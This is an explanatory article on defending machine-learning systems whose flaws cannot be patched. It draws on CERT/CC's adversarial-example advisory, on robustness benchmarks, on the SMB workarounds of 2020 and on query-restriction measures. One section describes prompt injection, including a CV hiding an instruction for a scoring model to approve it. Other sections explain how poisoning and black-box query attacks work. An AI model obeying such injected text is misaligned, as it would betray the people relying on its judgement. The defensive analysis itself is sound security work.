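# Protecting machine-learning systems from adversaries when the model cannot be fixed

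## Workarounds, and why some machine-learning flaws have no fix

In computer security, a workaround is a change to how people configure, connect or use a system that makes a known flaw harder to exploit while no fix is available or practical. Security teams constantly use workarounds for old machines that nobody can update and for new flaws that a manufacturer has yet to patch. Machine learning needs them because nobody has a patch for the best-studied attacks that make trained models give wrong answers, although researchers have published such attacks since at least 2004. Anyone who runs a vulnerable model has to look for protection outside it, by controlling what can reach it and limiting the harm a wrong answer can do.

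### Fixes and mitigations

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of a vulnerability from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that collects reports of software flaws and publishes advice on them. The centre defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Bad settings and changes in the outside world can therefore create vulnerabilities, as programming mistakes can. Buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until aeroplanes were invented, and stickers on a stop sign became a security problem only when cars began to drive themselves. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the policy might simply be a limit on the error rate. An attacker can violate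 that policy without changing any code, by feeding the model inputs that would otherwise be rare.

A fix removes the vulnerable part, either by patching the system or by retiring it. A mitigation leaves that part in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering the traffic that reaches a server. Workarounds are mitigations that change how a system is configured, connected or used. The most important workaround here is isolation, which means closing or restricting the paths by which an adversary can influence a component. The risk that remains after mitigation is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Unlike a fixed flaw, a mitigated one needs continued attention, because the original risk returns if someone undoes the mitigation.

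### Algorithm, model and system

People who report a flaw in "the AI" may mean the learning algorithm, the trained model, or the whole ML-enabled system. A learning algorithm is a mathematical procedure that engineers run on data to produce a trained model. The trained model, which Spring and colleagues call a model object, is in effect a file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and it has a version and a lifespan. An ML-enabled system includes that file, the sensors, the data processing, the software that uses the output, and the people.

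Whether a flaw can be fixed depends largely on where it is. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has had buffer overflows, a memory error that programmers have been patching for decades, and the existing process handles those well. A flaw in one particular model may also be fixable. Apple resolved a 2019 flaw in Face ID, its face-recognition software, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but it released no details, so it is unclear how complete the repair was.

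A flaw in the algorithm is worse than a flaw in one model, because every model the algorithm produces inherits it. Cryptography has had similar problems. Analysts found weaknesses in the DES cipher in the early 1990s, and others had practical attacks on the MD5 hash function by 2008. These flaws affected every product built on either one, but cryptographers had other ciphers and hash functions to move to. Spring and colleagues draw a closer comparison with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. It has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers also know safe ways to use it, so any vulnerability is blamed on the individual program that used it carelessly. But nobody knows a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks.

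### The 2020 advisory

On 19 March 2020 the centre (CERT/CC) published an advisory on this flaw under its own number, VU#425163. (People disagree about whether such flaws should also get the public identifiers that ordinary bugs receive.) The advisory concerns classifiers (models that assign each input to a class) trained by gradient descent.

The formal statement starts from ordinary training. Let $x$ be an input in numerical form, $y$ its correct label, and $f(\theta, x)$ the model's answer, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong an answer is. Training is a search for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

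$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta, x),\, y\big)$$

For a neural network this search is often too hard to complete, so engineers settle for an approximation, $\hat\theta$. Stochastic gradient descent reaches it in small steps: compute, on a handful of examples, which slight change to each number would lower the loss, make the change, and repeat. The vulnerability is then that an adversary can start from an input $x$ to which the finished network gives the label $y$, and find a second input $x'$ such that

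$$\lVert x - x' \rVert < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat\theta, x') = y' \neq y$$

where $y'$ is whatever label the adversary wants. An input like $x'$ is an adversarial example. The reason such inputs are findable is fairly intuitive: the calculation by which engineers adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss also works on $x$, and an attacker can run it in the direction that raises the loss.

CERT/CC describes $\epsilon$ as "arbitrary", which is too strong if taken literally. If a network classifies a photograph with some margin, a small enough change will not alter the label. In practice, though, an $\epsilon$ small enough for a person to see nothing wrong is very often sufficient to change the label on an undefended network.

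The difficulty of an attack depends on the adversary's access to the model. An attacker with full access has the model itself, and can inspect its internals and prepare everything offline. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and see outputs. Attacks succeed with either kind of access, but take more effort with query access. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, they took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware. The consequences depend on what the model is used for. An attacker who could choose the audio clip given to speech-recognition software could also choose the transcript it produced. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed road course by putting stickers on the road surface.

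Under the heading "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution to this problem". It gave two general recommendations instead. The first is to train models on adversarial examples and test them against known attacks. The second is defence in depth, which means putting the model inside a system whose other parts protect it from manipulation, as with any other software. The advice on defence in depth is only a few sentences long and names no particular layer or design.

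In its advisory, CERT/CC also dismisses two popular defences, pre-processing the inputs and hiding the model's gradient from attackers. It says both fail once the adversary knows about them. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack, and many defences that appear effective have never been tested against one.

### What adversarial training buys

Adversarial training changes the objective. Engineers stop minimising the loss on the examples as they come and minimise it on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within a set limit:

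$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(\theta, x + \delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

At each step, the training program first searches for the change $\delta$ to the example, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the current network's error. It then adjusts $\theta$ so that the network gets the altered example right. The program must repeat the search every time $\theta$ changes, so the method takes a lot of computation.

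Researchers usually measure robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the attack may change every colour value in a picture, each by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. An ordinary network's robust accuracy is typically close to zero.

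Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through the leaderboard in July 2026 and set the hardened models beside the best undefended ones. The leaders in each track were these:

| Benchmark | Largest change to any colour value | Clean accuracy, best undefended model | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy, most robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
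| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best CIFAR-10 entry classifies about three in four pictures correctly under attack. AutoAttack's success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is roughly one in five on pictures that the model would otherwise classify correctly. This is an enormous improvement on an undefended network, but it offers little protection against an adversary who can choose which picture to use or try again with another.

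The hardened models are less accurate on ordinary inputs. Part of the gap in the table comes from differences in design, because the best undefended models use different networks from the hardened ones. Bunzel therefore compared each hardened model with an undefended one of the same design, or the nearest design with a published score, and still found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 track. A company whose inputs are almost never hostile might reasonably choose an undefended model instead.

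All three records in the table come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which starts with networks that have already gone through adversarial training. It adds a small operation throughout each network that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. The rationale is that small variations around the average contribute little to correct answers but can be exploited by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

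Their tests also help show why the flaw survives training. Under an automated attack, one strong network, before they modified it, correctly classified 93.44% of the pictures it had trained on but only 73.87% of pictures it had never seen. Its accuracy without an attack dropped far less, from 99.15% to 93.27%. Resistance to attack carries over to new inputs much worse than ordinary accuracy does, and a deployed model receives only new inputs.

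The limit $\epsilon$ is a further weakness because real adversaries don't have to respect it. Spring and colleagues point out that an adversary who can alter a file on a real computer can usually alter it as much as they like, because permissions tend to be all or nothing. Hardening a model against one kind of change also doesn't protect it equally against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several ways of measuring the size of a change and found a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points on average.

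A more basic reason to distrust any robust accuracy figure is that it only measures how a model did against the attacks somebody tried. It is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack. An adaptive attack reduced that to 11%. The original test overestimated robustness because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to the attack without making wrong answers any harder to produce.

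Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They tested it with attacks that do not need gradients and with an adaptive attack, which lowered the score only slightly, so comparing it with the 11% case would be unfair. Still, a cautious reader might prefer the 73.71% scored by the network they started from. That network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robust accuracy grows with computing power, model size and data. It grows towards a limit below 100%, and it seems that some altered pictures will never get the right label.

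When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that their network had got wrong, people got many of them wrong too. In those cases the attack has arguably changed what the picture shows, so the "wrong" answer is not the model's fault. The 25-point shortfall on CIFAR-10 therefore overstates the flaw, because some of it comes from the test.

Robust accuracy is still improving, but the gains take a lot of data and training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% on the same CIFAR-10 test, using a different type of network and 50 million synthetic pictures. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is better than the record holder's. Increasing training from 2,000 passes to 10,000 raised the larger model's robust accuracy by less than three points. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion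 Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in both robust and clean accuracy from a change to the training recipe. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so somebody may well have beaten its best result, 75.28%, elsewhere. A few more points would not change the position of an organisation that needs a guarantee. CERT/CC wrote in 2020 that adversarial training makes a model significantly harder to attack but does not guarantee that it is safe, and that is still a fair description.

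### Prompt injection

Large language models have a flaw of their own that attackers can exploit without mathematics. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next one. An application developer writes instructions, adds the material the model should work on, and sends both as a single prompt. That material is often untrusted content, meaning anything that someone outside the system's circle of trust could have written or altered. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

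Security specialists tend to compare this with SQL injection, a problem they know well. Programs use SQL, a language, to send requests to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a request, so a visitor who types fragments of SQL can make the database carry out commands. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program fixes the form of the request in advance, with a marked gap for the visitor's text, and supplies the text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains, and cannot run it as a command.

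In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because language models have no equivalent fix. The article gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. The developer thinks of the scoring request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model processes both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, with no division between them.

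Developers can make prompt injection harder by trying to detect it, marking untrusted passages, or training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that an outsider without them can trick into acting on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they should expect it to persist, treat it as residual risk, and consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate that risk.

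His wording can mislead a reader who comes from the CERT/CC literature. He writes that parameterised queries mean SQL injection "can be properly mitigated" and that prompt injection may never be. In CERT/CC's terms, the parameterised query is a fix, since it removes the vulnerable construction. Prompt injection already has many mitigations, and he recommends several, but he doubts it will ever have a fix.

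The argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, as David C concedes by writing "a good chance". A model might learn to ignore instructions in data so reliably that the missing boundary hardly matters, but people could judge that reliability only by the attacks they had tried, and image classifiers are a discouraging precedent for learned protection. Practitioners do not seem to have changed their minds since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes the security researcher Ariel Fogel calling the problem unsolved, for the same reason that a model takes in its instructions and everything else as one sequence of tokens. Fogel works for a security company and has an interest in the problem staying alarming, but the technical point does not depend on that interest.

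The more a model can do, the more harm an attacker can cause by manipulating it. If the model has no tools, the result is a bad answer. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions such as sending email or changing files. For agents, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

### The question from 2020

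Training can make an attack harder but removes neither flaw, so any further protection has to come from the rest of the ML-enabled system. Spring and colleagues had reached this conclusion by 2020. They were confident that ordinary principles still applied, including least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. They also named places where an operator might intervene: the surroundings that a sensor observes, the sensor, the software before and after the model, and monitoring while it runs. But they found no guidance on combining these. They wrote that, after some fifteen years of research on attacking and defending models, they knew of no public discussion of how to build an ML system with workarounds that "isolate the algorithm from adversary interference". The closest work they cited was a group of six papers on "reactive defenses" in an earlier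 survey, which they thought probably corresponded to workarounds and mitigations.

Spring and colleagues gave the example of SMB, a protocol for sharing files between computers on a network. The standard advice is to expose an SMB service only to a trusted local network and never to the internet. This leaves the flaws in SMB unrepaired, but an attacker on the internet can no longer reach them. A file server can still do its whole job on a local network, but a malware detector can't be shielded from attackers in this way because it has to examine files they wrote. Spring and colleagues thought the need for workarounds was especially dire in systems of that kind.

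## How security teams protect ordinary systems they cannot patch

Security teams can keep attackers away from an unpatched flaw by blocking the vulnerable service at the edge of the network, dividing the network so that intruders cannot move around it, switching off the vulnerable function, filtering out known attacks, or disconnecting the machine. Each measure blocks only some paths to the flaw. One example is a serious flaw in SMB that became public nine days before CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent. Microsoft spelled out what each workaround for it did and did not protect.

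### The SMB flaw of March 2020

On 10 March 2020, the security companies Cisco and Fortinet published descriptions of a flaw in SMB and later deleted them, according to the trade publication Redmondmag (2020). Microsoft didn't release a patch until 12 March, so for about two days every organisation with an affected machine depended on workarounds. Those that couldn't install the patch at once depended on them for longer.

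The flaw, CVE-2020-0796, lay in the code that handles compressed messages, a feature Microsoft had only recently added to Windows. An attacker could send a specially made packet, a small unit of network data, to a computer that shared files, and could then run programs on that computer without logging in. Dormann (2020) gave the flaw the maximum base severity score of 10 in CERT/CC's note on it, *Microsoft SMBv3 compression remote code execution vulnerability*. An attacker might gain SYSTEM privileges, which amount to almost complete control of a Windows machine. Dormann also passed on reports that the flaw was "wormable", meaning that a malicious program could use it to spread between machines without help from users.

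A computer acts as an SMB server when it offers files and as a client when it fetches them, and the flaw affected both roles. To exploit the flaw in a client, an attacker had to set up a malicious server and persuade a user to connect to it.

The main workaround in Microsoft's *Windows SMBv3 Client/Server Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020) was to disable SMB compression. An administrator could do this with one command, without restarting the machine, and could undo it with another. Windows did not yet use SMB compression for anything, so disabling it did not slow systems or remove any function people relied on. The change stopped attackers without a login from exploiting the flaw on a server, but it did not protect clients.

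Even that limit was easy to misread. Redmondmag described the workaround as "just for Windows server", which an administrator could take to mean the Windows Server operating system. But a desktop computer also acts as a server if its owner shares a folder. *TR-58*, a notice from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, more carefully advised applying the workaround to every workstation that shares files, as well as to the servers.

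### Blocking the service at the edge and inside

Programs on a networked computer listen for connections on numbered ports, and SMB uses TCP port 445. A firewall at the edge of an organisation's network can read the port number on each incoming connection and block those to port 445, so malicious packets from the internet never reach the vulnerable code. The person writing this rule only needs to know which service contains the flaw. Microsoft called the block the best defence against attacks from the internet, but warned that attackers inside the network could still reach vulnerable machines.

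Blocking incoming connections also does not protect users from outgoing ones. Microsoft describes a common trick in which an attacker emails a user a link to a shared folder. If the user clicks it, their computer connects to the attacker's server and may send login credentials. Dormann therefore recommended blocking SMB in both directions.

Some organisations need to let SMB traffic through. Azure Files, Microsoft's cloud storage service, uses port 445, so a company that stores files there can't close the port entirely. Microsoft's *Preventing SMB traffic from lateral connections and entering or leaving the network* recommends opening it only to that service's addresses, allowing only version 3 of the protocol and requiring encryption. Someone then has to keep track of each exception and maintain it.

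To deal with attackers who are already inside, administrators can put the same kind of rule on each computer. A computer that shares no files doesn't need to accept SMB connections, so its own firewall can refuse them all. The firewall can also block outgoing SMB connections, except those the computer needs to make to file servers and to domain controllers, the servers that manage logins and settings for the whole organisation. An intruder who takes over one office computer then can't use SMB to attack another.

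File servers and domain controllers have to stay reachable because everyone depends on them. Microsoft warns administrators never to block SMB to them completely, and suggests accepting connections only from trusted addresses and devices. This is much weaker protection than a full block, because the intruder may be using a trusted device. Administrators can switch off SMB services on computers that do not need them, but most office machines do. A computer that belongs to a Windows domain stops receiving its centrally managed settings if its SMB client service is turned off.

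Blocking too much also causes problems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) guidance *Monitor or Block Server Message Block (SMB) Protocol CM0062* lists lost access to shared files, data and devices among the risks of blocking SMB. People who take a work laptop home may be unable to reach a printer or storage drive there. Microsoft suggests first studying the SMB logs to learn which machines use the service, then allowing only the servers they need.

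Administrators also have to check that the rules are still in force. The Windows firewall has blocked incoming SMB connections by default since 2004, but it allows them once an administrator shares a folder or changes the defaults. Microsoft tells administrators not to assume that a machine still has its original settings.

### Segmentation, one-way links and disconnection

Segmentation applies this reasoning to a whole network. Administrators list the machines and the connections each one needs, then group machines with similar needs into segments. Firewalls between the segments block every connection that is not on the list. In micro-segmentation, each segment may hold a single machine. Far fewer computers can then send anything to the vulnerable machine.

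The method matters more than it used to because the network perimeter now protects less. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) write in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that the perimeter "largely does not exist anymore", since most technology is now directly exposed to the internet. This is an overstatement for a factory or an office with a well-kept firewall, and the perimeter was still central to Microsoft's advice on SMB two years earlier. But a rule at the perimeter doesn't cover laptops used outside the building or cloud services hosted elsewhere.

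Segmentation is especially useful for equipment that will never get a patch. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of old operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The manufacturer no longer supports the software, the operator can stop the machines only in scheduled windows, and a break-in would do serious harm. They list network isolation and physical security as protections. These workarounds stay in place for as long as the machine does.

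Medical equipment can be in a similar position even when its manufacturer is still in business. Souppaya and Scarfone note that in highly regulated sectors where human safety is at stake, the manufacturer may make customers wait for an update until it has finished extensive testing and certification. A customer who installs the update independently may void the warranty and lose future support. A hospital therefore can't always apply an existing patch to a vulnerable scanner, but it can restrict the scanner's connections to the few computers that need its images.

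A one-way link, or data diode, is stricter than a firewall. A firewall is software that filters connections, and it can have flaws or bad settings. The hardware in a one-way link can carry data in only one direction, for instance because one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor. A power station can use one to send readings from its control network to the company's offices. Someone who breaks into the office network can read the figures but cannot send commands back over that link.

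The drawback of a one-way link is that many ordinary tasks need traffic in both directions. Most file transfers rely on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, so engineers have to put extra equipment at each end to imitate the missing replies. Even then, the sender cannot be sure that a message got through. Nobody can repair or update the control network remotely over the link. The link's direction determines what it protects. A link that only lets data out keeps commands from coming in but does not keep the data secret.

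The most drastic measure is to disconnect the machine from every network. This is also the least convenient, and an attack can still arrive on data that people carry in by hand. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems reportedly had no connection to the internet, but the worm could spread on USB drives. Disconnection can even lead staff to use removable media more often, because they can no longer download updates.

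### Virtual patching

Sometimes an organisation can't close the path to a vulnerable system because legitimate users need it. It can instead put a device in front of the system to inspect the traffic and discard anything that matches a known attack. Security companies call this virtual patching, but the name is misleading because an attacker who gets around the device can still exploit the flaw.

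Someone first has to work out how the attack differs from normal traffic and write a rule to detect the difference. The operator tests the rule on samples of both, installs it on the device and keeps checking that it works. A rule that is too narrow lets slightly altered attacks through, and one that is too broad blocks legitimate users. The SMB flaw would have been an easy case because Windows did not use SMB compression, so a device could have discarded every compressed message with little or no disruption.

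Network filters are quick to deploy, and one device can protect many different machines. *REFN* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A flaw discovered in it in 2021 affected hundreds of millions of devices, from web servers to smart cameras. A patch written for one kind of machine often fails on another, and some old devices can't accept updates at all. Cisco could instead write a filter and send it to its customers' network gateways, which carry their internet traffic. Updating a gateway this way can take seconds.

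Yu and colleagues trained a language model to write such filters for flaws that are already public. Another program ran each filter on samples of malicious and harmless traffic. The model received a reward when the filter stopped the attacks and a penalty when it let them through or interrupted normal use. The test covered 22 families of attacks and used a dataset that included 65 types of device. Yu and colleagues report 21.1% higher accuracy than the alternatives and an average of 3.65 hours to protect a device, compared with more than 60 days for ordinary patching.

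These numbers support the claim that filters can be much faster than patches. However, the comparison of 3.65 hours with 60 days is between a mitigation and a fix, and an organisation that has the filter still needs the patch. The accuracy figure compares the method with its rivals, so it does not show what share of attacks still gets through. All the figures come from a preprint by the people who built the system.

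The approach relies on the assumptions that attackers can't compromise the gateway or the cloud servers that write its filters, and that the gateway can either decrypt encrypted traffic or recognise an attack from the parts that remain readable. A gateway that decrypts everything is a valuable target. A filter on a gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't stop one infected device from attacking another on the same local network.

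An older kind of filter learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. This can catch attacks that nobody has described, but Yu and colleagues note that it may flag a harmless device simply because the device is new to the network. Patient attackers who send very little traffic can evade the filter.

### Choosing a workaround and ending it

Few organisations have time to study each new vulnerability and design the ideal response, so Souppaya and Scarfone recommend that they plan most of their responses in advance. An organisation first makes an inventory of its machines, recording what each one does, who manages it, how it connects to the network and what protections it already has. It then puts machines with similar needs into maintenance groups and writes a plan for each group. The plans cover routine patching, emergency patching, emergencies in which no usable patch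 exists, and machines that nobody can patch.

Souppaya and Scarfone list four basic responses to a vulnerability. An organisation can accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer some of it to another party (by buying insurance, for example) or avoid it by removing the vulnerable software. They count patching as a form of mitigation, using the word more broadly than CERT/CC does. But they and CERT/CC agree that only a patch or an upgrade removes the vulnerability and keeps all the software's functions.

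Security teams may have to apply an emergency workaround within hours, so they need the tools in place beforehand. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* describes a demonstration of such tools, which NIST built from commercial and open-source products. The scenarios include applying an emergency mitigation that administrators can reverse if it causes trouble, and isolating machines that nobody can patch.

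Souppaya and Scarfone recommend verifying that a workaround functions as intended, then monitoring it so that nobody switches it off unnoticed. They also want organisations to set and enforce dates for installing the patch and removing an emergency workaround. The removal date is easy to neglect because a forgotten block does no obvious harm until somebody needs the path and reopens it without knowing why it was closed. Microsoft recommended installing the SMB patch even on machines where administrators planned to keep the workaround.

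For equipment that will never get a patch, security engineers should approve long-term protections for each group of machines in advance, and add others when a new flaw appears that those protections don't cover. From time to time, the organisation should ask whether the protections still work well enough and whether the machine is still worth the cost of protecting it. Many organisations probably skip the second question, because nobody has a reason to raise it while the old machine still does its job.

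On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets rules for which flaws US federal agencies must deal with first. It revoked and replaced two earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reports. Agencies must set the urgency of a fix by four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Exposure is the criterion that agencies can change by isolating a machine. Taking it off the public internet lowers the priority of its flaws, although the agency still has to deal with them.

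The directive also requires agencies to tag all their publicly exposed machines and to confirm their exposed internet addresses and domain names every quarter, which should turn up some that people had forgotten. In certain cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. The same check makes sense after a workaround, because closing a path does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

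### Four conditions for success

The measures above differ in cost and strength, but whether one of them succeeds depends largely on four conditions.

1. **Legitimate use does not need the blocked path.** Disabling SMB compression was almost free because nothing used it. Blocking SMB to a file server would defeat the server's purpose. Where people need the path, the organisation has to make exceptions or filter the traffic, and both give attackers something to work with.

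2. **A machine can check the blocking rule.** A firewall can compare a port number with 445 without any judgement about what the sender intends. A virtual patch has a harder task, since it has to recognise an attack among legitimate messages that may resemble it.

3. **No other path reaches the vulnerable part.** The SMB flaw could be reached through a server or a client, from outside or inside the network. Administrators need an up-to-date inventory to know which paths exist, and they have to include those that don't run over a network, such as USB drives.

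4. **Someone can test the result.** An administrator can try to connect to port 445 from outside and see the attempt fail, then open a shared file from an office computer and see that it still works. Both tests are necessary, because a rule that blocks everything would pass the first. They also need repeating, since a change the next day can reopen the path.

The three main SMB workarounds do well on most of these and badly on one:

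| Condition | Disable compression on servers | Block port 445 at the edge | Allow SMB only to named servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate use does not need the path | Yes, Windows did not use compression | Mostly, with exceptions for cloud storage | Yes, if the list of servers is complete |
| A machine can check the rule | Yes, it is one setting | Yes, it is a port number | Yes, it is a list of addresses |
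| No other path remains | No, clients are still vulnerable | No, attackers inside can still connect | No, the named servers are still reachable |
| Someone can test the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, but on every computer |

No single workaround blocked every path of attack, so the advice in March 2020 was to combine them. With all three in place, an attacker on the internet couldn't reach the flaw directly, and an intruder on an office computer couldn't use it against a neighbouring machine or the file server. Until the organisation installed the patch, an intruder who took over a permitted file server by some other means, such as a stolen administrator's password, could still use that server to attack every client that connected.

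Blocking rules are harder to write for a trained model. A port number identifies SMB traffic whatever the sender intends, but nobody has an equally simple way to tell an adversarial example from an ordinary photograph.

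## Restricting who can query the model, and how often

A security team that can't recognise a hostile input can still check who sent it and how many inputs that person has sent. These checks are as mechanical as testing whether a port number is 445, and they are the closest machine learning has to a rule that only trusted computers may reach an SMB service. They work well when the model serves a known group of people. If anyone can sign up, they mostly make attacks slower and more expensive, and the extra cost can be surprisingly small.

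### The paths to a model

In its 2020 advisory, CERT/CC wrote that, with sufficient effort, an adversary can succeed by knowing any one part of the machine-learning process, whether that is the training data, the results of training, the model or the data it handles in operation. A defender can turn this into a list of paths to restrict:

| Path | What an adversary can do with it | Measures that restrict it | Who can still use it |
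|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant examples that change what the model learns | Accept data only from known sources and check their signatures | A dishonest or compromised source |
| Stored weights | Copy the model and prepare attacks offline | Keep the file on the operator's own machines, with least privilege | Insiders, and owners of devices that contain the model |
| Live inputs | Submit adversarial examples | Authenticate users, run the model offline, limit the rate of queries | Legitimate users, and outsiders whose material they submit |
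| Returned outputs | Use each answer to improve the next input, or to copy the model | Return less detail, detect series of similar queries | Attackers who need few answers or none |

### Training data and stored weights

In a poisoning attack, an adversary adds examples to the training data to change what the model learns. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked people at 28 organisations which attack on their models would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples.

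The obvious workaround is to control where the data comes from. The FBI's *AI Data Security*, an information sheet published with partner agencies in May 2025, recommends digital signatures, records of each dataset's origin and secure storage. According to Cyber Exchange's summary of the sheet, *National Cyber Security Centre*, organisations should use authoritative sources as far as possible, keep the records of origin in a signed database, and check hashes whenever they store or move data.

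A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and the company that trains the model recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If either check fails, the company rejects the file. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also recommends authenticating trusted revisions with signatures, so engineers can tell an authorised correction from tampering.

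A program can do all this without judging the data, but a signature shows only who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. If the supplier collected its pictures from the open web, an adversary could have posted some of them before the supplier signed the files. The problem is worse for a model that learns from its users' messages, because the users themselves supply the training data.

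The stored weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, need the same protection as any secret file, because whoever obtains them has full access to the model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that monitoring is useless against such an attacker because the defender can't see what the attacker does offline. A company can keep the weights from its customers by running the model on its own servers, but if it ships the model inside a phone or a car, it has to assume that a determined owner will eventually extract them.

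### Offline models and one-way transfer

The strictest way to limit live inputs is to run the model where outsiders can't reach it. Factories and power stations already isolate much of their equipment, and governments have started to publish advice on adding AI to such equipment. The most detailed advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote.

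CISA and its partners advise operators to ask suppliers whether an AI product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function, so operators should settle in advance when they can switch AI features off. New connections, such as remote access, need approval and should go through the plant's existing gateways. The agencies also want operators to log who uses the AI system and how much data leaves through it. These logs should identify the system separately from people and ordinary machines.

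When the model has to run outside the industrial network, the agencies prefer to have a program inside the plant push selected readings or summaries out to it, so that the model never has a standing connection into the plant. For data that must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit. One example they give is a predictive-maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service.

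One-way transfer mainly protects the plant from the model. An intruder in the office network might still feed the model false readings, and a maintenance crew might then act on a false recommendation. To protect the model as well, the operator has to control who can write to the staging area and who can query the model.

Moving data out also creates new risks. The agencies warn that adversaries could use a central collection of operational data to plan a more targeted attack on the equipment, and that momentary measurements such as voltages may stay available much longer once someone trains a model on them. Keeping the model offline avoids some of these risks but makes it harder to update, and the agencies want operators to update and revalidate models regularly. Their advice is voluntary and based on long experience with industrial networks rather than tests on models. They offer no measurements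 of how well it works.

### Why answers help an attacker

A company that sells access to a model can't take it offline, and an attacker can learn a little about the model from every answer. An attacker who can only query the model can't calculate which small changes to a picture push it towards a wrong answer, and has to infer them from its answers. Some attacks estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different versions of the picture and comparing the answers. Others start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and gradually make it look more like the original, checking with queries that the label stays wrong. Both approaches need many queries, most of them very similar to one another.

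The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each answer reveals. Some services return only a label, such as "dog", while others return a score for every label. If a change to the input lowers the score for "dog" from 90% to 89%, an attacker who sees scores can detect the effect, but one who sees only the label can't.

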